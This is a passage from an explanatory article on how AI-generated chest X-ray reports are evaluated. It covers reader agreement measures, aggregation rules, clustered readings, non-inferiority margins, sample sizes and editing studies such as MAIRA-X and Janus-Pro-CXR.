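Readers recorded missing sentences and sentences with errors, and marked each as critical (clinically significant) or insignificant. They then scored the report from 1 (a critical error) to 3 (acceptable as it stood). For example, missing a large pleural effusion would be critical, while missing a hiatal hernia after surgery would be insignificant.

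The original reports had been edited after the radiologists signed them. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had removed signatures, dates and notes about discussions with colleagues. Clues of this kind could identify an original in the Flamingo-CXR study. GPT-4o had also copied extra information from the impression into the findings, and the researchers had replaced very short normal reports with a standard text. Any mistake GPT-4o introduced counted against the radiologist.

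| Readings that found | MAIRA-X reports (95% interval) | Original reports (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 4.6% (3.6–5.6) | 3.0% (2.3–3.9) |
| No change needed | 79.4% (77.4–81.2) | 84.5% (82.8–86.1) |
| At least one omission | 12.7% (11.0–14.2) | 8.0% (6.7–9.3) |
| At least one sentence error | 12.3% (10.8–14.0) | 11.0% (9.5–12.4) |

Readers found critical errors about one and a half times as often in MAIRA-X's reports, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0057), although Sharma and colleagues call the rates comparable. Both kinds of report did better on the Target Set than on the L&T Set.

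The researchers also compare the 4.6% with a rate of 18% for Flamingo-CXR, although they note that the two studies used different data. The Mayo readers also found few critical errors in the original reports, so part of the difference between the two rates probably comes from the cases, the readers and what they counted as a critical error.

The intervals are about as narrow as they would be for 1,800 independent readings. Three readings of the same report are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that nine other radiologists would have been stricter or more lenient.

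### Three positions for one catheter

The readers flagged 671 sentences, including missing sentences they added. For 553 of these (82%), only one of the three readers flagged a problem. The share was 85% in the original reports and 80% in MAIRA-X's.

The readers agreed more often than they would have by chance. Each flagged only about 2.5% of the sentences, so if they had chosen at random, more than 95% of the flagged sentences would have had a single flag. Still, most of the errors in the study's totals were flagged by only one of the three radiologists who read the report.

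The study also counts agreement loosely. Two readers counted as agreeing if they both changed the same sentence or both added something to the same report, whatever they wrote. In one published example, MAIRA-X reported that the tip of a new neck catheter was correctly positioned in the upper superior vena cava, the large vein that leads into the heart. The first radiologist placed the tip in the right brachiocephalic vein, further from the heart. The second described the catheter as looping into a vein on the right side of the neck. Both scored the report 1, and the third accepted it unchanged. The study counts the first two as agreeing, although they described different positions. A doctor who believed either of them would probably reposition the catheter, while one who believed the third would leave it in place.

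### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two readers give the same answer. It is misleading for rare errors, because two readers who rarely flag anything will agree on almost every report.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases in which the two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each reader flagged as many reports as they actually did but chose them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

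In an invented example, two readers each check 100 reports for a rare error and for a common one:

| | Rare error | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers flag it | 1 | 47 |
| Only the first reader flags it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second reader flags it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither flags it | 93 | 47 |
| Observed agreement, *p*ₒ | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ | 92.3% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |

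For the rare error, each reader flags 4% of the reports. By chance, they would both flag 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the reports and both pass 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so they would agree on about 92.3%. Their observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since the readers agreed on only one of the seven reports that either of them flagged. But it also depends on very few reports. If two of each reader's four flags had matched instead of one, kappa would have been 0.48. Publishing the four counts along with kappa lets others see how many flagged reports it depends on.

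In *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists graded 100 chest X-ray reports from the researchers' model, as well as shorter versions in which a language model had kept only the abnormal findings. They agreed on the error grades for 79% of the short versions, but kappa was only 0.095. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement. Chance agreement was this high because most of the reports had no error.

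When the same radiologists sorted the full reports by risk to the patient, they agreed on only 55%. Kappa was still higher, at 0.303, because their answers were spread more evenly over the categories and chance would have produced only about 35% agreement. They also agreed on whether each short version was safe. Mondal and colleagues list kappa as undefined for that task because both readers gave every report the same label, so *p*ₑ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

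Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a scale with ordered grades, researchers can use weighted kappa, which penalises a difference of one grade less than a difference of two. *RadJEPA* (2026), which introduces an image encoder for chest X-rays, uses weighted kappa for its graded scores and plain kappa for a yes/no flag. It also reports that, for every plotted pair of graders, more than 90% of scores were within one point of each other. Agreement within one point is easy to achieve on a short scale. On MAIRA-X's three-point scale, two readers would differ by more than one point only if one found a critical error and the other found nothing wrong.

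### Krippendorff's alpha and Kendall's W

Cohen's kappa compares two readers at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of readers and allows for missing readings, which is useful when nobody grades every report. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between readings of the same report, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if researchers pooled all the readings and paired them at random. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha is also 0.22 for the rare error in the table, so it has the same problem with rare errors as kappa.

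Kendall's W measures whether readers put the reports in the same order from worst to best. Researchers rank the reports by each reader's scores and add up the ranks that each report receives. If all the readers agree on the order, these sums differ as much as possible and W is 1. If the readers' scores are unrelated, the sums tend to even out, but with only a few readers W stays well above 0. The following formula converts W into *r̄*, the average rank correlation between pairs of readers, where *m* is the number of readers:

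$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

With three readers, unrelated scores give a W of about 0.33. Sharma and colleagues report an average W of 0.44, which they describe as moderate agreement. But by this formula, and assuming the usual correction for tied scores, that value corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.16, which most researchers would call weak. Most reports received the top score, so the readers had few differences in rank to agree on. W was slightly higher for MAIRA-X's reports (0.45) than for the originals (0.42), but the difference could be due to chance.

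### Agreement depends on the question

Readers can agree well on one type of error and poorly on another in the same reports. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, measured this for breast imaging. Four attendings (senior doctors who supervise residents) and four residents compared 100 drafts by residents with the final versions that attendings had signed. No AI had written these reports. For each pair, readers answered yes or no to three questions:

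- Did the draft leave out or add a finding?
- Did it omit or misuse a standard descriptive term?
- Did its BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the images are, conflict with its own description?

| Problem in the draft | How often attendings said yes | Alpha, all eight readers (95% interval) | Alpha, attendings | Alpha, residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 33.5% | 0.767 (0.679–0.842) | 0.813 | 0.723 |
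| Descriptions | 38.75% | 0.595 (0.506–0.680) | 0.646 | 0.586 |
| Diagnosis | 15% | 0.567 (0.395–0.695) | 0.648 | 0.518 |

Readers agreed most on whether a finding was missing or extra. Agreement on diagnosis was lower, possibly in part because fewer drafts had that problem, and its interval is wide. Agreement on descriptions was also lower, but rarity can't explain this because attendings flagged descriptions most often. The attendings agreed with each other more than the residents did on all three questions, although the two groups' intervals overlap.

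The readers compared only text, and the software highlighted every passage that the attending had added or removed. Their disagreements therefore came from how they read and judged the text. Readers who must also interpret an X-ray and decide whether a doctor overlooked something on it have further reasons to differ.

### Why readers disagree

Some disagreements come from oversights. After readers had graded the drafts, Verdone and colleagues showed them GPT-4o's answers for the same drafts. One reader commented "I missed that !" and another admitted to misreading. Only two of the 311 comments were of this kind, but readers wrote most of their comments when they found GPT-4o's feedback unhelpful, so the number of oversights may be higher. Training is unlikely to prevent lapses of attention when someone reads several hundred reports. A second look helps more, because a reader who has overlooked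 a catheter will usually see it once a colleague points it out.

Other disagreements come from the image itself. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) compares each radiologist's labels with those of the majority. Kappa was 0.81 for hiatal hernia but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, a whitening of the lung that can be faint and have several causes. These values may be somewhat too high if each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), weighted kappa between annotators of MIMIC-CXR images was 0.62 for pleural effusion and 0.11 for lung opacity. On another set of X-rays, it was 0.42 for lung opacity, so agreement depends on the images and annotators as well as the finding.

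Doctors also agree more easily that a finding is absent than that it is present. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists independently labelled 500 chest X-rays. All five agreed that atelectasis was absent in 200 cases and present in only 32. They were split on the other 268, more than half of the X-rays.

A case from the MAIRA-X study shows how an ambiguous X-ray affects the grading of reports. The original report described no consolidation and a normal-sized heart. One radiologist added an opacity in the right lower lung that might be infection or collapse. Another added an opacity behind the heart and called the heart enlarged, and the third changed nothing. The three might agree after discussion, but the X-ray would be no clearer, and the junior doctors might just defer to the senior ones. A CT scan or a later X-ray would be more useful.

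Readers can also agree that a statement is wrong but disagree about whether it matters. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents an automatic metric, reports agreement between experts who counted errors in body CT reports. Agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors and 0.40 for the number of significant ones. Significant errors are less common, which may partly explain the difference.

In the MAIRA-X study, residents gave a score of 1 more often than senior radiologists did (p = 0.003) and a score of 2 less often (p = 0.016). The two groups accepted a similar share of reports without changes, so they seem to have differed mainly in how serious they considered an error. The case of the catheter tip in the axillary vein received all three possible scores, also because readers set different thresholds for severity. In this borderline case, Sharma and colleagues print the first radiologist's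 correction twice, perhaps by mistake, once as a critical error and once as a clinically insignificant one.

Definitions and training should help most with these differences, especially if the practice round includes borderline cases. Readers could then decide, for instance, whether misstating a catheter's tip position is a critical error when the report already advises moving the catheter.

Differences in style also cause disagreement, even when readers agree on the facts. At the hospital where Verdone and colleagues worked, some of the 18 breast imaging attendings give the size and position of every cyst, while others write only that there are benign cysts in both breasts. The researchers found that most disagreements about descriptions were over whether such a difference was clinically significant or merely stylistic. A list of required contents, like the one researchers can use for omissions,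 would settle many of these cases. Telling readers to ignore style, as Sharma and colleagues did, is less effective if readers disagree about what counts as style. Neither study compared agreement before and after training, so it is uncertain how much such rules would improve agreement.

To find out which of these causes matters most, researchers can return the disputed reports to the readers after the independent grading. Each reader would see the others' corrections without names and choose one of four answers: "I missed this", "I looked and don't see it", "It is wrong but doesn't matter", or "This is a matter of style". Researchers should still publish the agreement from the independent grading, because readers who have seen each other's answers are no longer independent.

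### A second look by senior radiologists

Sharma and colleagues used a narrower second review, limited to critical errors. The three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which at least one reader had flagged a critical error, and decided by majority whether the error was critical. After this review, critical errors remained in 3.1% of MAIRA-X's reports and 1.2% of the original reports.

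The design uses senior radiologists' time efficiently because they review only reports with a critical flag, and most reports had none. It works well when one reader's threshold is too strict or a reader saw something that wasn't there. However, the reviewers also took part in the first round, so they could be judging their own earlier decisions.

The main limitation is that the review could only remove critical errors from the total. If all three readers missed a small pneumothorax, or noticed it but wrongly considered it insignificant, nobody looked at that report again. The rates after consensus therefore include only confirmed errors, and the true rates could be higher.

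A rough calculation shows how many errors three readers could miss. Suppose that all 671 flagged sentences contained real errors, that all errors were equally easy to spot, and that each reader found them independently. If only one reader flagged 82% of these errors, each reader must have found just one error in six. All three would then miss (5/6)³, or about 58%, of the errors in the reports. The true share is probably much lower, since many flags reflect thresholds and style, and some errors are far more obvious than others. But the flagged reports alone aren't enough to work out how much lower. This also matters to developers who want to use the flagged sentences as training data, because an unflagged sentence may still be wrong.

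To estimate how many critical errors the readers missed, researchers could add a random sample of reports without a critical flag to the consensus review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The sample would have to be fairly large. If the reviewers found no critical errors in 100 such reports, the true rate among unflagged reports could still be as high as 3%, about the same as the confirmed rate for MAIRA-X. With 300 reports and no critical errors, the upper limit would be about 1%.

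## From individual ratings to a study result

The error rates in the MAIRA-X study changed when three senior radiologists re-examined the critical errors, although the X-rays and reports were the same. The researchers had applied a different aggregation rule, which is a way to combine several readers' judgments of one case into one result. Every study with more than one reader per case needs such a rule, and the same ratings can support very different main findings depending on which rule researchers choose.

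### How the aggregation rule changes the headline

Suppose that readers judge independently and that each finds the AI report equal to or better than the original 43% of the time, which is the overall share for American cases in the Flamingo-CXR preprint. Each reader then prefers the original 57% of the time.

With two readers and an "at least one" rule, the AI report fails only if both readers prefer the original. It succeeds in 68% of cases:

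$$1-0.57^2=0.675$$

With four readers and an "at least half" rule, it fails if none of them, or only one, finds it equal or better. Any of the four could be that one reader, so the formula counts this possibility four times. The result is 58%:

$$1-0.57^4-4\times0.43\times0.57^3=0.576$$

With a strict majority of four, the AI report needs three or four favourable readers, and succeeds in only 22% of cases:

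$$4\times0.43^3\times0.57+0.43^4=0.215$$

Real readers' judgments are not independent, because they look at the same X-ray and the same two texts. If readers always agreed, every rule would give 43%. The middle column of this table shows a situation between these extremes, where the AI report has a 73% chance with each reader in half of the cases and a 13% chance in the other half.

| Rule | Independent readers | Readers who partly agree | Readers who always agree |
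|---|---|---|---|
| Count every reading | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| At least one of two | 68% | 59% | 43% |
| At least half of four | 58% | 51% | 43% |
| Strict majority of four | 22% | 36% | 43% |

The Flamingo-CXR readers were closer to the first column than the last. On abnormal American cases they preferred the original about 58% of the time, so two independent readers would both prefer it in 34% of cases, and the actual figure was 38%. The "at least one" rule therefore raised the AI report's success rate from about 42% to 62%.

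An "any reader" rule, under which one reader's judgement is enough, favours the AI report in a preference test but counts against it in an error count. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, at least one of the three readers flagged 369 sentences in MAIRA-X's reports and 302 in the original reports, including sentences the readers added. At least two readers, a majority, flagged 74 and 44. The researchers expected a majority vote to improve MAIRA-X's results but leave its performance relative to the originals about the same. In these counts, moving from any reader to a majority reduced the gap from 67 sentences to 30, but MAIRA-X's reports went from having 22% more flagged sentences than the originals to 68% more.

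### Reading the MAIRA-X consensus figures

The same thing happened when the senior radiologists reviewed the critical errors.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X reports free of critical errors | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| Original reports free of critical errors | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The review lowered both critical-error rates by a similar amount, but because the originals had fewer errors to begin with, their rate fell by 60% while MAIRA-X's fell by about a third. A hospital that wants to know how many additional errors to expect needs the difference between the two rates, which is about 19 per 1,000 after the review. The ratio of the rates better shows how much riskier one kind of report is than the other, although it is unstable when the rates are this low. Researchers should publish both rates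 so that others can calculate either figure.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of readings or of reports. The figures before the review are almost certainly shares of readings, because the margin of error on MAIRA-X's rate is one point, and with 600 reports it would be about 1.7. Sharma and colleagues give no denominator for the figures after the review, but 96.9% cannot be a share of 600 reports, since 581 reports would be 96.8% and 582 would be 97.0%. They may have counted readings again, or left out some reports, for example because the X-ray was unreadable.

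If the later figures count readings, about 56 of the 1,800 readings of MAIRA-X's reports still had a critical error after the review. Those readings could come from as few as 19 reports, if all three readers flagged each one, or as many as 56, if only one reader did. Between 3% and 9% of the reports would then have a confirmed critical error. If the later figures count reports instead, they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

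### Why 8,580 readings are not 8,580 cases

In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) had four radiologists grade reports on 2,145 chest X-rays. The radiologists accepted a report if they would have endorsed it as their own without changes. Across 8,580 readings for each source of reports, they accepted 70.5% of the domain-specific model's reports, 73.3% of those by other radiologists and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

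The same readers ranked the AI report first of the three in 60.0% of readings. So in at least a third of all readings, they ranked the AI report first even though the radiologist's report was also acceptable. The AI reports did slightly worse on acceptance but much better on ranking, so whether a headline favors them depends on which result it uses.

Some of the printed counts for this study are wrong. The abstract gives the AI reports' acceptance as 6,047 of 8,680, but the percentage is correct only if the total is 8,580. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues report that 11.3% of the AI readings, "1527/8580", had false-positive findings. But 1,527 of 8,580 is 17.8%, which is the review's figure for false negatives in the radiologists' reports. A table in the same review gives 971 of 8,580, which is 11.3%. The original study's abstract contains no false-positive counts, but 971 is almost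 certainly correct. The radiologists' reports had 831 false-positive readings, so the AI reports had 140 more. Using the misprinted count, the difference would be 696.

A larger problem for anyone interpreting these numbers is that the readings come in groups of four. If an AI report misses an obvious pneumothorax, the first radiologist will probably reject it, and so will the other three. Their readings confirm the first one but reveal little about how the model performs on other patients. Statisticians call such data clustered. If *n* is the number of reports, *m* the number of readings of each and *ρ* the correlation between two readings of the same report, the readings are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

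$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent independent readings | Margin of error on the 70.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,580 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.2 | 5,363 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3,432 | ±1.5 points |
| 1 | 2,145 | ±1.9 points |

The Flamingo-CXR preferences on abnormal American cases imply a correlation of about 0.2, but the correlation will be higher where errors are obvious. The number of patients therefore matters more than the number of readings. The emergency-department study by Lim and colleagues had about 8,600 readings but only 478 patients.

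### Analysing repeated readings

The simplest solution is to resample by case. Researchers draw X-rays at random from their sample, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with. Each time they draw an X-ray, they include every reading of both its reports. They calculate the result for this new sample, repeat this 1,000 times or more, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing readings individually would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

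Sharma and colleagues resampled "the dataset" 1,000 times but do not say whether they drew X-rays or individual readings. They also report p = 0.0057 for the difference in critical errors. A simple test that treats the 1,800 readings of each kind of report as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01, while the same test with 600 readings of each kind gives 0.13. The correct p-value depends on how strongly the readings were correlated and how much precision the comparison gained from using the same X-rays for both kinds of report.

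A mixed model estimates the effects of the report's source, the case and the reader together. For a yes/no judgment such as acceptance, it can take this form:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{AI}+u_i+v_j$$

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that reader *j* accepts a report on case *i*, and AI is 1 for a generated report and 0 for an original. The term *u*ᵢ allows for easy and difficult cases, *v*ⱼ allows for lenient and strict readers, and *β*₁ measures the difference between the two sources. This approach is useful when not every reader grades every case. But the version above assumes the difference between sources is the same for all readers, so researchers often need another term that lets it vary.

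Resampling by case has a similar limitation. It shows how the result might change with other patients, but not with other readers. Researchers who want to generalise to radiologists beyond those in the study need multi-reader multi-case analysis, which treats both the readers and the cases as samples. Its uncertainty has three main parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat d)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{readers}}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{JN}$$

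*J* is the number of readers, *N* is the number of cases, and *d̂* is the estimated difference between AI and original reports. The first part does not shrink when researchers add cases.

In an invented example, four readers each grade thousands of reports. One accepts the AI reports 3 percentage points more often than the originals, and the others accept them 1, 5 and 8 points less often. The average is 2.75 points in favour of the originals, close to Hong and colleagues' result. But with only four readers who differ this much, the 95% interval runs from about 10 points in favour of the originals to 5 points in favour of AI, even with unlimited cases. Hong and colleagues suggest a larger pool of radiologists with more varied training, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*.

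### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues in South Korea, in which seven thoracic radiologists graded reports written by AI and by radiologists. When "acceptable" meant needing at most minor revision, 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports qualified (p = 0.36). When it meant needing no revision, the figures were 66.8% and 75.7% (p < 0.001). The headline finding that the reports were similarly acceptable therefore depends on the looser definition, since the AI reports were clearly worse under the stricter one.

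Even the first result does not show that the two kinds of report are equally acceptable. A p-value of 0.36 means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a difference that matters, and a very small study would almost never produce a statistically significant result. In their Northwestern emergency study, Huang and colleagues described the AI and radiologist reports as similar in accuracy, although the AI reports had 50% more clinically significant discrepancies.

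To show that AI reports are not meaningfully worse, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin *δ*, the largest disadvantage they would tolerate. For acceptance rates, they can claim non-inferiority if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −*δ*:

$$\text{lower limit of }(p_{\text{AI}}-p_{\text{original}})>-\delta$$

Mishandling the clustering of readings by report can change whether a model passes a non-inferiority test. In Hong and colleagues' study, the acceptance rate was 2.8 points lower for AI reports. If all 8,580 readings of each source were independent, the confidence interval for this difference would run from 1.5 to 4.2 points. With a margin of 5 points, the AI reports would be non-inferior, although also significantly worse. If the four readings of each report were identical, the interval would run from 0.1 to 5.5 points,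 and the study would not show non-inferiority. Both calculations ignore any gain in precision from grading the two reports on the same X-rays.

The margin should depend on what the outcome means for patients. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable for acceptance without revision if a radiologist will edit the report anyway. For critical errors, the same margin would allow the 3.0% rate of the original reports in the MAIRA-X study to rise to 8.0%. With a margin of 2 points, MAIRA-X would fail, because the interval for its disadvantage would run from about 0.4 to 3.0 points even if all the readings in that study were independent. Researchers could ask the clinicians who will use the reports how many additional critical errors per 1,000 they would accept in return for faster reporting. They should record the answer before the study, because anyone who has seen the results can choose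 a margin that the model will meet.

Careless grading makes non-inferiority easier to claim. If readers overlook most errors or choose scores almost at random, good and bad reports will receive similar ratings. Researchers can guard against this by including reports they expect to be worse. In Hong and colleagues' study, readers accepted GPT-4Vision's reports less than half as often as the others, which shows that the readers could at least recognise large differences in quality.

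### How many reports a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between critical-error rates of 3.0% and 4.6%. They usually choose a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. The standard formula gives the number of independent reports they need in each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.030\times0.970+0.046\times0.954)}{(0.046-0.030)^2}\approx2{,}240$$

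The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting half the difference would take roughly four times as many reports.

With three readings of each report, as in the MAIRA-X study, and a correlation of 0.2 between readings of the same report, researchers would need about 1,040 reports of each kind, or 3,130 readings, to match 2,240 independent reports. That is fewer than half as many reports but about 40% more readings.

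These calculations assume that the two groups contain different X-rays. Most researchers instead use a paired design, in which readers grade a generated and an original report for every X-ray. This alone halves the number of X-rays, from about 4,480 to 2,240. Pairing can save more if both reports tend to have errors on the same difficult cases. When both are wrong or both are right, the case does not favour either source, so the sample size depends on how often only one report has an error:

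$$n_{\text{pairs}}\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c-d^2)}{d^2}$$

Here *b* is the share of cases with a critical error only in the generated report, *c* is the share with one only in the original, and *d* = *b* − *c*.

| Both reports have a critical error | Only the generated report | Only the original | X-rays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (expected by chance) | 4.46% | 2.86% | 2,240 |
| 1% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1,710 |
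| 2% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1,100 |

In the American part of the Flamingo-CXR preprint, both reports had a clinically significant error in 27% of the cases where either did. With the same overlap, researchers would need about 1,330 X-rays here, provided they analyse the results as pairs.

A non-inferiority study can need even more reports. If both kinds of report had a true critical-error rate of 3.0%, researchers would need about 4,570 independent reports in each group to rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point, and about 1,140 in each group to rule out two points.

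### What researchers need to publish

In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues assessed 68 technical validation studies with their own framework and rated none at low or moderate risk of bias for the handling of failed reports. Leaving out failed reports can change a result considerably. If a model produces no usable report for 10% of X-rays and readers accept 70% of the rest, its acceptance rate is 63% across all X-rays, but 70% if researchers leave out the failures.

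The review's recommendations draw partly on the 2024 update of the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), a reporting guideline. The first five items below follow the review's recommendations, and the last three apply only to studies with several readers per case.

1. What each percentage counts (patients, examinations, reports, readings or sentences), with its numerator and denominator.
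2. Whether readers knew the source of the reports.
3. How many reports the model failed to produce or made unusable, and how the analysis treats them.
4. Separate counts of omissions and false statements.
5. Enough counts or summary statistics for others to recalculate the result.
6. The number of readers per case and the aggregation rule, including how it treats ties.
7. How the analysis allows for repeated readings of the same case and for differences between readers.
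8. The planned sample size and any non-inferiority margin, with the reasons for choosing them and evidence that the researchers did so in advance.

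## Grading drafts that a clinician has edited

If a radiologist edits every generated report before signing it, the referring clinician never reads the unedited draft. To evaluate this use, researchers grade the edited report and compare it with one a radiologist wrote for the same patient without a draft. They also measure how long each report took, how much the radiologist changed, and which errors the radiologist left in or introduced. The Flamingo-CXR researchers inserted readers' corrections into the drafts afterwards, so their experiment covered only part of this evaluation.

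### Why grading the draft is not enough

Suppose that drafts contain an average of *d* clinically significant errors, that radiologists remove a share *c* of them, and that they add an average of *n* new ones while editing. The edited reports then contain

$$E_{\text{edited}}=(1-c)\,d+n$$

errors on average. In an invented example, 100 drafts contain 30 errors. Radiologists remove 80% of them, so six survive, and they add four of their own, which makes ten. If the same radiologists make eight errors in 100 reports without drafts, the tool has made their reports slightly worse, even though they caught four out of five of its errors.

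A more accurate draft doesn't necessarily lead to a more accurate final report. If the next version of the model makes only 12 errors, but radiologists trust it more and remove just half of them, six errors remain, as before. This tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. Aidoc (2026), a company developing a drafting tool for chest X-rays, lists it among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

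According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, the company's models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, under a research protocol. In *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, the company says that, in internal results on the same technology, its drafts had clinically significant errors no more often than radiologists' original reports, and radiologists who used the models became 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays. The quality results concern unedited drafts, while the efficiency results come from radiologists who were editing them, so neither shows how many errors were left in the reports those radiologists signed, which a hospital would also want to know.

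To measure how well editing corrects a draft, researchers have to save the draft before anyone changes it and grade both versions against the same images. They can also plant known errors in drafts and count how many the radiologists remove, but only with old cases, since a planted error could harm a patient who is waiting for a report. Researchers should count omissions separately from false statements, because when a draft leaves out a nodule, nothing in the text prompts the radiologist to look for it.

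### The Janus-Pro-CXR study

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study in which researchers enrolled patients as they came in and tested the AI's draft reports during their care. The model, Janus-Pro-CXR, has one billion parameters and can analyse an X-ray on a laptop in one or two seconds. Its developers adapted Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first to chest X-rays and then to the reporting style of 27 Chinese hospitals.

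The study took place at three hospitals in China and included 296 patients with suspected chest disease. The researchers randomly assigned 20 residents with one to three years' experience to two groups of ten. For each patient, a resident from one group could edit a draft from the model, while a resident from the other group wrote a report without a draft. Senior radiologists then reviewed and revised the reports before release.

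Five radiologists with 8 to 15 years' experience graded the residents' reports, apparently as they stood before the senior revision. They scored quality from 1 to 5, scored agreement with a reference report, and chose the better of two reports, with no ties allowed.

| | With AI draft | Without draft | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 4.36 | 4.12 | 0.25 (0.216–0.283) |
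| Agreement score | 4.30 | 4.14 | 0.16 (0.119–0.200) |
| Preferred by at least three of five graders | 54.3% | 45.7% (by subtraction) | |
| Reading time in seconds | 120.6 | 147.6 | 27.0 (19.2–34.8) |

The preference result is the weakest of the four. With 296 patients, the 54.3% preference rate has a margin of error of almost six percentage points, so the graders may have had no preference. They preferred the model's unedited reports to the residents' unassisted ones in only 30.4% of cases. A draft can therefore still be a reasonable starting point for a resident's report even when graders usually prefer what residents write unassisted.

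The researchers timed residents from when they began examining the X-ray until the report was complete. They calculate that a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays a day would save 90 minutes. This estimate assumes the saving lasts through a full day of reading, and it excludes the time seniors spend revising reports, which drafts might increase or decrease. In another 50 patients with both front and side views, the residents with drafts were 33 seconds faster and again had higher quality scores (4.37 against 4.16).

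The study excluded patients who had earlier chest X-rays. Its results therefore don't apply to follow-up X-rays, where a draft could report a change that hasn't occurred or miss one that has.

### How much the quarter-point gain means

The graders did not know which reports the model had written, though the residents knew whether they had a draft. The paper does not report separately whether graders could tell an assisted report from an unassisted one, and a grader might have recognised the model's stock phrases. Telling them apart was probably difficult, because graders in an earlier test on older cases struggled to distinguish the model's reports from the hospitals' published ones.

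The reference report is a more serious concern. It had to be one that senior physicians had revised and signed. If the graders used the same patient's final report, the senior who finalised it had already seen both residents' versions, one of them based on the model's draft. Any wording or diagnosis the senior kept from the assisted report would have raised that report's agreement score. Researchers can prevent this by having someone who has seen neither version write the reference.

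The agreement scores are also hard to translate into errors. The researchers say they used RADPEER, but its standard scores stop at 3, so averages above 4 must come from an adapted scale on which higher is better. An average on such a scale combines the number of disagreements and their importance into one figure.

The quality score has the same problem. On a five-point scale, an average gain of 0.25 could mean that one report in four improved by a point, or that one in 16 went from the worst score to the best. The second would matter far more to patients. The standard deviation was 0.80 without drafts and 0.50 with them, which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented some very low scores. That would also explain why the graders preferred assisted reports only slightly more often. But a low score may reflect a dangerous error or just a badly organised report. The researchers write that better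 reports can directly reduce missed diagnoses and misdiagnoses, but they did not measure either. The share of reports with a clinically significant error in each group would have been a better test.

Residents with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for residents without them, a difference of about 48 patients that could have affected treatment. The researchers suggest that the drafts made residents more confident, so that "possible bilateral bronchitis" became "bilateral bronchitis". The extra diagnoses may be pneumonias that the other residents missed or were unwilling to name. They may also be false alarms copied from the drafts, in which case some patients would have received unnecessary antibiotics. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the unedited drafts mentioned pneumonia and check the diagnoses against CT scans or the patients' later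 course.

The interval around the quarter-point gain is too narrow. With the published spreads, 296 pairs of scores would be very unlikely to produce it, so the researchers probably counted all five graders' scores of each report as independent. If the graders had agreed perfectly, the correct interval would be about 0.17 to 0.32. That interval still excludes zero, but it doesn't account for differences between the residents.

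### Different radiologists, or the same ones twice

With only ten residents in each group, one group may have been faster or more careful from the start. If the residents' individual average times had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, two random groups of ten would typically differ by about 13 seconds even if the drafts had no effect. In one assignment out of 20, they would differ by at least 26 seconds, nearly the whole gain in the Janus-Pro-CXR study.

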